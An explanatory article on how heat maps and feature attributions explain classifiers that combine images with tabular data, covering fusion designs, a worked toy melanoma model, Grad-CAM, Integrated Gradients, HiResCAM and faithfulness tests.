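# Explaining classifiers that use an image and a table: heat maps, feature attributions and what they show together

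## How a model decides from an image and a table, and what an explanation claims

A multimodal classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts cases into categories using more than one kind of input, or modality. A common pairing is an image with a row from a table, such as a brain scan with the patient's age and memory-test results, or a close-up photograph of a mole with the patient's age and sex. *MulTaBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, contains 20 datasets that pair images with tables, from medicine, e-commerce and other fields.

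The models are usually neural networks, and people can't read the reason for a prediction from the millions of numbers inside a network. Researchers therefore add explanations after training. For the image, the explanation is usually a heat map, which colours the regions that contributed most to the prediction. For the table, it is usually a bar chart with one bar per column. *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that showing both has become common in research on Alzheimer's disease, but that earlier studies had not established whether the explanations are stable across groups of patients.

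### From a patient to a probability

Brima and colleagues' own model has a typical design. It classifies each patient as cognitively normal, having mild cognitive impairment, or having Alzheimer's disease. Its inputs are an MRI scan of the brain, stored as a cube of 128 × 128 × 128 brightness values, and a row of seven clinical and demographic facts. These include age, education and the result of the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and orientation.

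The scan goes to an image encoder, in this case a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place, and later filters work on the maps of earlier ones. The encoder finally condenses about two million brightness values into a vector, a list of 128 numbers, none of which has a name or an obvious meaning. A much smaller network, the table encoder, turns the seven facts into a vector of 64 numbers.

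The model then combines the two vectors, a step called fusion. In the simplest version that Brima and colleagues tested, it joins them end to end into one list of 192 numbers. A final block of layers, the head, computes 64 intermediate values from that list and then three scores, one per diagnosis. A score (or logit) can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 would give probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. With only two possible answers, a single score *s* is enough. The probability of one of them is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5.

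Brima and colleagues kept the encoders separate partly to make the model easier to explain. Each vector comes from one modality, so a heat-map method can trace the image vector back to the scan, and a tabular method can trace the table vector back to its columns. But fusion joins the two vectors and the head mixes all 192 numbers, so what a column adds to the score may depend on what the scan contained.

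### Averaging, concatenation and cross-attention

One way to combine images and tables is to train a separate model on each and merge their outputs. If the image model gives a probability of 0.9 and the table model 0.5, an equal-weight average gives 0.7. Sruthy and Navamani (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a review of 76 studies, that this approach is practical because the system still works when one input is missing. However, neither model uses the other's data, so the system cannot learn that an image sign matters more for some patients than for others.

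Joining the vectors end to end, or concatenation, is a common baseline for skin lesions, according to *GAMF-Net* (2026). If the joined vector goes straight into one final layer, the score is a weighted sum of the image numbers plus a weighted sum of the table numbers, so the table's contribution is the same whatever the image shows. *Combining 3D Image and Tabular Data* (Pölsterl, Wolf and Wachinger, 2021) identifies this purely linear contribution as the design's weakness. Several layers with a non-linear step between them remove the restriction. *Automated Ensemble Multimodal Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) describes a network of this kind, trained on concatenated image and table features, that can capture interactions (effects that depend on two inputs together).

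Cross-attention uses one modality to weight the parts of the other. Suppose the table encoder produces a separate vector for each column. The model turns the image vector into a query, and each column's vector into a key and a value. It compares the query with every key, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Two patients with identical table rows but different images can therefore have their columns weighted differently.

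Cross-attention does not always work this way. In the version that Brima and colleagues tested, the whole table row is a single vector. With only one key, the attention weight is always 1, so the attention step just adds a transformed copy of the table vector to the image vector. They describe the mechanism as re-weighting the clinical information for each patient, but according to their formula, any such re-weighting must come from the normalisation and the layers that follow.

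Other designs bring in the table earlier. Pölsterl and colleagues multiplied each of the image encoder's feature maps by one number and added another, both computed from the image and the table. On a three-way dementia diagnosis, their model reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0.622, 0.021 above the best competing design. *GAMF-Net* argues that more flexible mixing can be hard to train on small, unbalanced datasets, so its model leaves the image's path to the decision unchanged and adds clinical information to the score at the end.

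Papers are inconsistent in how they name fusion methods. Sruthy and Navamani classify concatenation of feature vectors as early fusion, while Brima and colleagues call the same operation late fusion because it happens after the encoders.

No one design is consistently best in more recent results. Brima and colleagues measured performance by AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. On patients from their main dataset, the table alone scored 0.879, ahead of cross-attention at 0.855 and concatenation at 0.850. On an outside dataset, the scan alone scored 0.910 and concatenation 0.909, while the table alone fell to 0.798. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion*, also from 2026, reports that performance rose from 88.6% with the image alone to 92.6% with both inputs, although the table alone scored only 11.1%. A table's performance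 by itself is evidently a poor guide to how much it adds to an image.

The choice of fusion affects the explanation even when accuracy is similar. Brima and colleagues applied SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values (a feature's average effect over all orders of adding the features), to the table branch of both fused models. The attributions differed between the two designs for patients with identical clinical data.

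### A worked classifier

With a toy model small enough to check by hand, we can say exactly what an explanation should contain. The model estimates whether a skin lesion is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from three features that are each 0 or 1. Two come from the image. *L* is 1 if the lesion has an irregular border, and *R* is 1 if there is a ruler in the picture. The third, *A*, comes from the table and is 1 if the patient is over 60. A real encoder would have to extract *L* and *R* from pixels, but the toy model takes them as inputs.

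score = −2 + 1.5*L* + 0.5*R* + 1.0*A* + 1.0(*L* × *A*)

Only eight kinds of patient are possible:

| Irregular border (*L*) | Ruler (*R*) | Over 60 (*A*) | Score | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
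| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

The patient whose prediction needs explaining has all three features, so their score is 2. A patient with none of them has a score of −2. An explanation must account for the difference of 4. The score is more convenient to use here than the probability, because the same change in score can change the probability by different amounts. Raising the score from −2 to −1.5 adds 0.06 to the probability, while raising it from −0.5 to 0 adds 0.12.

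The ruler is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Clinicians place rulers beside the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often next to cancers (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026, *CAMEO*). *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) described an algorithm that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the image contained a ruler. To reproduce this fault, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021, *Skin Deep Unlearning*) skewed their training data by removing benign images with rulers and duplicating malignant ones, then tested the model on photographs with rulers superimposed. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) still lists rulers among the artifacts known to mislead skin-cancer models.

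The term *L* × *A* combines the image and the table, adding a point only when the border is irregular and the patient is over 60. Real diagnoses can have this structure. *MulTaBench* gives the example of certain line-like markings on a chest X-ray, which may indicate acute infection in a non-smoker but only long-standing change in a smoker. A head with several layers can reproduce the toy model's joint term, but averaging two separate predictions cannot, and neither can a single linear layer after concatenation.

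### What an attribution claims

An attribution is a number that an explanation method gives to one input feature to represent that feature's contribution to one prediction. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the notation φᵢ(*x*) for the attribution of feature *i*, given a model *f* and an input *x*. The features may be table columns, whose attributions are shown in a bar chart, or pixels, whose attributions are shown in a heat map.

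A feature's contribution is always measured against a reference value (or baseline), which stands in for the feature when a method treats it as absent. In the toy model, 0 is the natural choice for every feature. If the reference were instead a patient over 60 with a regular border and no ruler, the gap to explain would be 3 instead of 4, and age would contribute nothing. Real inputs have no such natural zero, because every patient has an age.

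Attributions of this kind are local, meaning that each applies to one patient. A global description covers the model's behaviour over many patients. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by whether the importance score changes with the input. People often build a global description from local attributions, for instance by averaging the size of each feature's attribution over all patients, but this loses detail. In Brima and colleagues' study, the Mini-Mental State Examination was the most important column overall, yet its attributions for the class of mild cognitive impairment clustered around zero.

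A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone can change its output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses the Dummy axiom, which requires a feature's attribution to be zero if changing the feature never alters the output, whatever values the other features take. The toy model relies on all three of its features, including the ruler.

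*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A heat map that lit up only the irregular border would satisfy most dermatologists, but it would be wrong for the toy model, which also uses the ruler. A map that lit up both would be more faithful but would look like a malfunction. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) describes plausibility as dependent on the user's knowledge and biases, so user studies can measure it, but they cannot measure faithfulness.

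With the toy model, anyone can check an explanation's faithfulness against the formula. There is no such reference for a real network, so researchers use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations of language models, still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem.

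### The model, the data and the disease

Even a faithful attribution shows only what the model responds to. Readers easily misread it as showing what information the data contain or what causes the disease.

A feature can carry information that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. They left out body mass index. One way of computing Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, while another gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues defend both. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation that is "true to the model", since only features in the bank's formula can change the bank's decision. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response may prefer one that is "true to the data".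 *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still uses this distinction.

Conversely, a model can rely on a feature that carries no information about the answer. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. In their simplest case, a measurement *X*₁ equals the target *Y* minus an unrelated nuisance *X*₂, and the best model adds *X*₁ and *X*₂ to recover *Y* exactly. *X*₂ alone carries no information about *Y*, but changing *X*₂ while holding *X*₁ fixed changes the output. Haufe and colleagues doubt that "using a feature" is a clear notion here, because in the real system a change in *X*₂ would also change *X*₁, and the output would stay the same. The phrase "with the rest held fixed" in the definition of reliance makes the term clear, but it describes a change that might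 never occur in a patient.

Methods that look inside the network can also mistake a correlation in the audit images for something the classifier uses. Rane and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier on images without a microscope lens artifact, so it could not learn to use the lens as a shortcut. They then audited it on images in which they had inserted the lens mostly beside melanomas. A linear probe, a simple model that tries to read a concept off a network's internal values, attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the lens, and the figure rose as the lens and melanoma became more correlated in the audit images. Rane and colleagues' own method, which accounts for correlations among the concepts and the diagnosis, attributed less than 1% to the lens in the last two layers.

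A feature that affects a model's output does not necessarily cause the condition the model predicts. Haufe and colleagues note that treating a symptom may change the output without changing the underlying condition. In the toy model, an irregular border is a sign of melanoma, not a cause, and cropping the ruler out of the photograph would lower the score without changing the lesion.

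## How a heat map over the image is computed

A heat map method takes a trained network, one patient's inputs and one output score, and assigns a number to each pixel or region of the image without changing the network. Four common methods are the plain gradient, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. Their numbers have different units, and only Integrated Gradients is designed so that its numbers add up to a difference in score. In a model that also takes a table as input, the patient's table row can change all four heat maps.

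### The plain gradient

The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. If a pixel's gradient is 0.02, raising its brightness by a small amount *d* raises the score by about 0.02*d*.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. In such a model the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image *x*₀ a linear formula approximates it:

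*f*(*x*) ≈ *w* · *x* + *b*, where *w*ᵢ = ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ at *x*₀

The gradients take the place of the weights. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, finds them all in a single pass from the score back to the pixels. A colour pixel has three brightness values and therefore three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three, so a bright spot on their map marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot, up or down. They used the raw score instead of the probability because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

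A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, even though reducing the input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Similarly, when strong evidence pushes part of a network into a range where its output is flat, the pixels that supplied the evidence can have gradients near zero.

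### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. The attribution of a patch *p* is the drop that covering it causes:

φₚ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *p* covered)

One of their photographs showed a Pomeranian with a ball. Covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. Strong activity inside a network is therefore a poor guide to what affects the output.

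The patient in the worked classifier has all three features and a score of 2. Covering the irregular border changes *L* from 1 to 0 and lowers the score to −0.5, a drop of 2.5. Covering the ruler instead lowers the score from 2 to 1.5, a drop of 0.5.

Each drop is the effect of one patch with everything else still present, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. This causes problems when patches contain overlapping information. Suppose two patches show the same sign of disease and either one is enough to produce the full score. Covering one alone leaves the score unchanged, so both get an attribution of 0, although covering both would lower the score. If the network needs both patches, covering either one removes the whole effect, so the two drops add up to twice the drop from covering both.

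Occlusion is also slow because the network has to run again for every position of the square. A larger square needs fewer positions but gives a coarser map. Filling the square with something other than grey could give different drops.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids the problem of flat stretches by collecting gradients along the way to the image instead of only at the end. Sundararajan and colleagues start from a reference image *x*′, for instance an all-black one, and move in a straight line to the actual image *x*. With a black reference, the path is the photograph gradually brightening from nothing. The attribution of pixel *i* is

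IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered. The integral is the pixel's average gradient over the path, and the factor in front is the total change in the pixel. For the function that flattens at 1, the gradient on the path from 0 to 2 is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is how much the function rose.

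The attributions always add up in this way, a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

The attributions sum to the total change in score because of the chain rule. A small step along the path changes the score by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times the change in that pixel. Adding up these products over all the steps gives both the total change in score and the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal.

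A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, and recommend checking the total and adding points if it is not close enough.

*RiVaT-Fuse* (Xu, Liu and Liang, 2026) reports this check for a model that combines a retinal photograph with 16 clinical and demographic facts. One of the model's outputs is the log odds (the single score *s* of a two-way classifier) of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling in the retina. For one patient, the log odds were 10.12 with the original photograph and −5.67 with a blurred version and the same table row. The pixel attributions should therefore have summed to 15.79, and their sum was within 0.03 of that. With 256 points on the path, the error was below 2.6% for all 24 combinations of patient and output examined. With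 32 points on a different set of patients, the error exceeded 10% in 24 of 72 combinations. In one of these it reached 116%, but there the blurring had changed the output by only 0.0003 of a disease grade, so even a tiny absolute error was a large percentage.

Xu and colleagues point out that pixels' shares can add up to the correct total even when individual shares are wrong, because errors in different pixels can cancel. There is also more than one way to divide the total. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two features, and the first feature rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the score's whole increase of 1 to the first feature, because that feature stays the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

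They nevertheless argued that Integrated Gradients is special because, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two features that play identical roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims. They prove four replacements, each of which uses a different set of requirements to single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. Anyone who rejects one of the requirements can still reasonably choose another method.

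### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps inside the network instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use the maps from the last convolutional layer, which they expect to offer the best compromise between complex patterns and location. Earlier layers respond to simpler patterns, and the layers after it lose the information about where things are in the image.

To illustrate the steps, suppose the worked classifier has two feature maps, each a 2 × 2 grid. The first map responds to irregular borders and has a 1 in its top-left cell, where the lesion is. The second responds to rulers and has a 1 in its bottom-right cell. All other cells are 0. *L* is the sum of the first map's cells, and *R* is the sum of the second's.

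After running the patient's data through the network, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map. It then averages the gradients within each map to get one weight per map:

*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*f*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

*A*ᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and *Z* is the number of cells. For our patient, who is over 60, each additional unit of *L* adds 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 to the score, so every cell of the border map has a gradient of 2.5 and the map's weight is also 2.5. The ruler map's weight is 0.5. In a real network the gradients usually differ from cell to cell, and the average discards those differences. Grad-CAM can therefore highlight regions the network does not use, as *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows. The variant HiResCAM addresses this fault by skipping the averaging.

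Next, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with 0:

heat map = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ᵏ)

The toy map now has 2.5 in the top-left cell, 0.5 in the bottom-right and 0 in the others. No value was negative, so the last step changed nothing. For the opposite answer, "not melanoma", the score is −*s*, so the weights would be −2.5 and −0.5. The last step would then set both negative cells to 0, and the map would be blank.

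Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because they want only the regions that support the chosen class. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than just the object of that class. To find regions that count against a class, they reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging.

The map is still much smaller than the image. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it was a grid of 14 × 14 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide each cell corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, typically by bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a distance-weighted average of the nearest cells. This interpolation produces the rounded blobs in a Grad-CAM picture, so they don't show the shape of what the network detected.

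Finally, the software rescales the values to fit a colour scale, usually by dividing each by the largest. In the toy map, the lesion's value becomes 1 and the ruler's becomes 0.2. The colours therefore show how values compare within one map, but not how large the effects were.

### Units and totals

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks used in geoscience, distinguishes sensitivity, which is measured in units of output per unit of input, from attribution, which is measured in units of output. The study illustrates the difference with the function sin(*X*₁) + cos(*X*₂). When both inputs are 0, the output is 1, all of it from the cosine. But the gradient is 1 for *X*₁ and 0 for *X*₂, so a gradient map would highlight only *X*₁.

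| Method | Unit of each number | Sign | Adds up to a score difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Score per unit of brightness | Often dropped | No |
| Occlusion | Score | Kept | Only in special cases |
| Integrated Gradients | Score | Kept | Yes, the difference from the reference image |
| Grad-CAM | Score before rescaling, none after | Negative values removed | Not in general |

If a researcher explains a probability instead of a score, "score" in the table becomes "probability". Zeiler and Fergus, for example, recorded probabilities. Xu and colleagues also explained an expected grade, which is the average of the disease grades 0 to 4 weighted by their probabilities. Those attributions are in grades, so they can't be ranked together with attributions in log odds.

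Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value converts the score's sensitivity to that pixel into the pixel's contribution to the score. This is the crudest version of Integrated Gradients, with a black image as the reference and the gradient taken only at the end of the path, at the image being explained. According to Sarpong and Commey, the products add up to the difference in score between the image and the reference only if the model is linear.

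Grad-CAM's values also start out as amounts of score, because Grad-CAM multiplies the activity in each feature map by a weight that gives the change in score per unit of activity. In the toy map, the cells add up to 3 before rescaling, which is exactly the amount by which the two image features raise this patient's score. The two amounts match because the toy score is linear in the feature maps once age is fixed, and because no cell was negative. With several non-linear layers after the feature maps, the total generally doesn't match, and Sarpong and Commey warn against treating these maps as a pixel-by-pixel division of the score.

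### How the table enters the heat map

All four methods compute how the image affects a score that also depends on the table. The way the model combines image and table determines whether the table changes the map.

Suppose the image encoder computes a number *z* from the image, the table encoder computes a number *t* from the table, and the score is 2*z* + *t*. The gradient of the score with respect to *z* is always 2. A pixel's gradient is 2 times the pixel's effect on *z*, and that effect depends only on the image. Two patients with the same image therefore get the same gradient map, whatever their tables contain.

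Now let the score be 2*z* + *t* − 3 if that is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Networks replace negative values with 0 in this way throughout their layers, an operation called a ReLU. Suppose two patients have the same image, with *z* = 1, but different values of *t*. If *t* is 2, the expression equals 1 and the gradient on *z* is 2, so the map is normal. If *t* is 0, the expression equals −1, so the score is 0 and stays 0 when *z* changes slightly. The gradient is therefore 0 and the map is blank.

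The value of *t* also affects the other methods. Covering the region that produces *z* lowers the score from 1 to 0 when *t* is 2, but doesn't change it when *t* is 0. With a reference image for which *z* is 0, the Integrated Gradients attributions sum to 1 when *t* is 2 and to 0 when *t* is 0. Grad-CAM's weights contain the gradient on *z* as a factor, so they are all 0 when *t* is 0. A reader could easily take the blank map to mean that the encoder found nothing in the image, even though *z* is still 1.

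In the worked classifier, the joint term *L* × *A* has a similar but milder effect. An irregular border adds 2.5 to the score of a patient over 60 and 1.5 to that of a younger patient. The ruler adds 0.5 in both cases, but its brightness on the rescaled Grad-CAM map is 0.2 for the older patient and 0.33 for the younger one. It looks more important in the younger patient only because the border adds less to that patient's score.

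Even an additive model can give maps that vary with the table if the researcher explains the probability instead of the score. With a score of 2*z* + *t* and *z* = 1, the gradient of the probability with respect to *z* is about 0.21 when *t* is 0 and 0.035 when *t* is 2, because the probability curve is flatter near 1. Every pixel's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the map's pattern stays the same.

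In real models, the table can affect the map in more ways. Xu and colleagues' model uses the table to set how much attention each part of the retina receives. Pölsterl and colleagues' dementia model uses the table to adjust the feature maps, so both the feature maps and the weights Grad-CAM gives them can vary with the patient's clinical data. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to networks that combine a photograph with a written question, where the gradients also pass back through the fusion step. For a photograph of a fire hydrant and a question about its colour, the map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its cap.

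A heat map from such a model therefore depends on the values in the patient's table. Xu and colleagues say explicitly that they compute their Integrated Gradients maps "while keeping metadata fixed". Holding the table fixed also limits what the attributions can add up to. For the patient in the worked classifier, Integrated Gradients with age held at 1 gives 2.5 to the border and 0.5 to the ruler, a total of 3. The full difference between this patient and one with none of the features is 4. The remaining 1 is the effect of age in a patient without an irregular border, which cannot appear on a heat map of the image.

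Recomputing the map for the same image with a different table row is a simple way to see how much the table affects it. If the unscaled map changes, a caption such as "the regions the model used" is incomplete unless it also gives the clinical data used to compute the map.

### Location without a reason

A Grad-CAM map may highlight a mole without showing whether the network responded to its colour, border or texture. This is partly because the map is coarse, so the edge and interior of a small lesion can fall into the same cell. But a finer grid would not solve the problem, because the weighted sum merges feature maps that respond to different things.

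Suppose three feature maps are active over the lesion, and they respond to colour, borders and texture respectively. Their weighted values are 2, 0.5 and 0 in one network, and 0, 0.5 and 2 in another. Both sets add up to 2.5, so the heat maps are identical, although the first network relies mainly on colour and the second on texture. A researcher could inspect the three values before adding them, but a real network's feature maps have no labels, so the researcher would have to work out what each one responds to.

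Selvaraju and colleagues recognised this limit. Their map for the class "tiger cat" located the cat but did not show why the network had chosen that kind of cat. They therefore multiplied the map by the output of guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that gives much finer detail but has faithfulness problems of its own. The combined picture showed the stripes, pointed ears and eyes more clearly.

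Pixel-level maps can sometimes narrow down which visual properties a classifier uses. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the rims of the lesions received positive attributions and the interiors negative ones. They reasonably concluded that the network focuses on the boundary, but colour and brightness also change most abruptly at the rim, and the map does not show whether the network responds to those changes or to the outline's shape. The usual way of drawing such maps also removes evidence about colour, since Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest of the three colour gradients and Sundararajan and colleagues combined the three channels into one value. Occlusion cannot separate these properties either, because a grey square hides colour, border and texture together.

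To tell these properties apart, a researcher has to change one at a time, for instance by recolouring the lesion without altering its outline, and measure the score again. The table row has to stay fixed during the test, and the result may hold only for that row. In the worked classifier, smoothing the border would lower the score by 2.5 for a patient over 60 and by 1.5 for a younger one.

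## When a heat map does not reflect the model

Researchers test whether a heat map is faithful by setting up cases in which they already know some of what affects the score. They cut a network off from part of the image, replace its weights with random numbers, or train it on data that follow a known rule. Grad-CAM passes a well-known test of this kind and fails another.

### Grad-CAM's averaging step

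Suppose a network has one feature map, a 2 × 2 grid with a 4 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and a 0 in the other two. The score is the top-left cell times a weight of 1, so it equals 4 and the bottom-right cell has no effect on it.

The gradient of the score is 1 for the top-left cell and 0 for the other three. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients into a single weight of 0.25 and multiplies every cell by it. Both corners get a value of 1, so the heat map shows two equally bright spots, although only the top-left one affects the score.

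Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

heat map = Σₖ (∂*f*/∂*A*ᵏ) ⊙ *A*ᵏ

The symbol ⊙ stands for cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, the top-left cell gets 1 × 4 = 4 and the bottom-right cell gets 0 × 4 = 0, which is correct.

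Averaging can also hide a difference in sign. If the weights were 3 for the top-left cell and −1 for the bottom-right, the bottom-right cell would lower the score by 4. The average gradient would be 0.5, so Grad-CAM would give both corners a value of 2, as if both supported the class. HiResCAM would give them 12 and −4, which add up to the score of 8.

The sum is correct because this network computes its score as a weighted sum of the cells. Draelos and Carin prove that if a single layer of weighted sums follows the last convolutional layer, HiResCAM marks only locations the network used. Many networks, including the ResNet and DenseNet families, average each feature map to one number before that layer. All cells of a map then have the same gradient, so Grad-CAM's averaging has no effect and the two methods produce the same heat map. Neither method has a guarantee for networks that end in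 several such layers.

Models that combine an image with a table often have several layers after fusion. In the earlier example, the score is 2*z* + *t* − 3, or 0 if that is negative. Suppose *z* is the sum of the cells in one feature map. With *z* = 1 and *t* = 2, the gradient on each cell is 2, so HiResCAM's values add up to 2, but removing the image signal lowers the score by only 1, from 1 to 0.

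### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and related methods on a full-sized network. They modified VGG16, a standard image classifier, so that its last feature maps were grids of 14 × 14 cells, and fixed at 0 all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the next layer. Each cell responds to a patch of the image that overlaps with its neighbours' patches, so some pixels in the lower part of the image can still influence the score through the upper rows of cells. The lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, which make up 24% of the image, cannot influence the score.

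The masked network's first answer was still correct for 66.5% of validation photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask.

Each test image contained two animals of the same kind, one in the part the network could use and one mostly or wholly in the part it could not. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 images. They joined strips from two photographs for the first set and had an image generator draw one animal stacked on another for the second.

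They scored each heat map by dividing the square root of the sum of its squared values in the unseen region by the same quantity for the whole map. A faithful map would score 0. A map of one even colour would score about 49%, the square root of 0.24, although the unseen region covers only 24% of the map.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
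| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Grad-CAM did better than a uniform heat map, but it regularly highlighted an animal that could not have affected the score. EigenCAM did slightly worse than a uniform heat map. All the methods in the table except HiResCAM apply a single weight to each feature map.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM's error occurs in a simple untrained network whose lower half is masked. The averaged weights in such a network are random, so the weighted sum in a masked cell is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with 0, which makes the average positive. The lower bound they proved for this average grows with the brightness of the image at that point. Grad-CAM can therefore highlight any part of an image where there is something to detect, whether or not the later layers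 use it.

HiResCAM has a different fault. Its gradients are 0 in the bottom nine rows of cells, so its enlarged map is blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image cannot affect the score. Pixels in the rest of the blank area, 37% of the image, can affect the score through the overlapping patches, so a ruler there could raise the score without appearing on the map. The error comes from enlarging the grid, which treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it.

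### Replacing the weights with random numbers

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and after each step compared the new heat maps with the originals. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact.

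One measure of similarity was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Another was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of light and dark.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so they passed. Guided backpropagation, the modified gradient method that Selvaraju and colleagues used to sharpen their map of a tiger cat, did not change even when every weight was random. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, their combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. The fine detail in these maps is therefore not evidence of what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues obtained very similar pictures from an edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a trained network.

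Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the attributions, and the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The photograph stays visible in the heat map whatever the gradients are because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the reference image, so a black pixel always gets 0 when the reference is black.

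Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new images. Integrated Gradients still produced maps that clearly showed the shape of a handwritten digit. An analyst who looked only at the map could mistake it for a sensible explanation.

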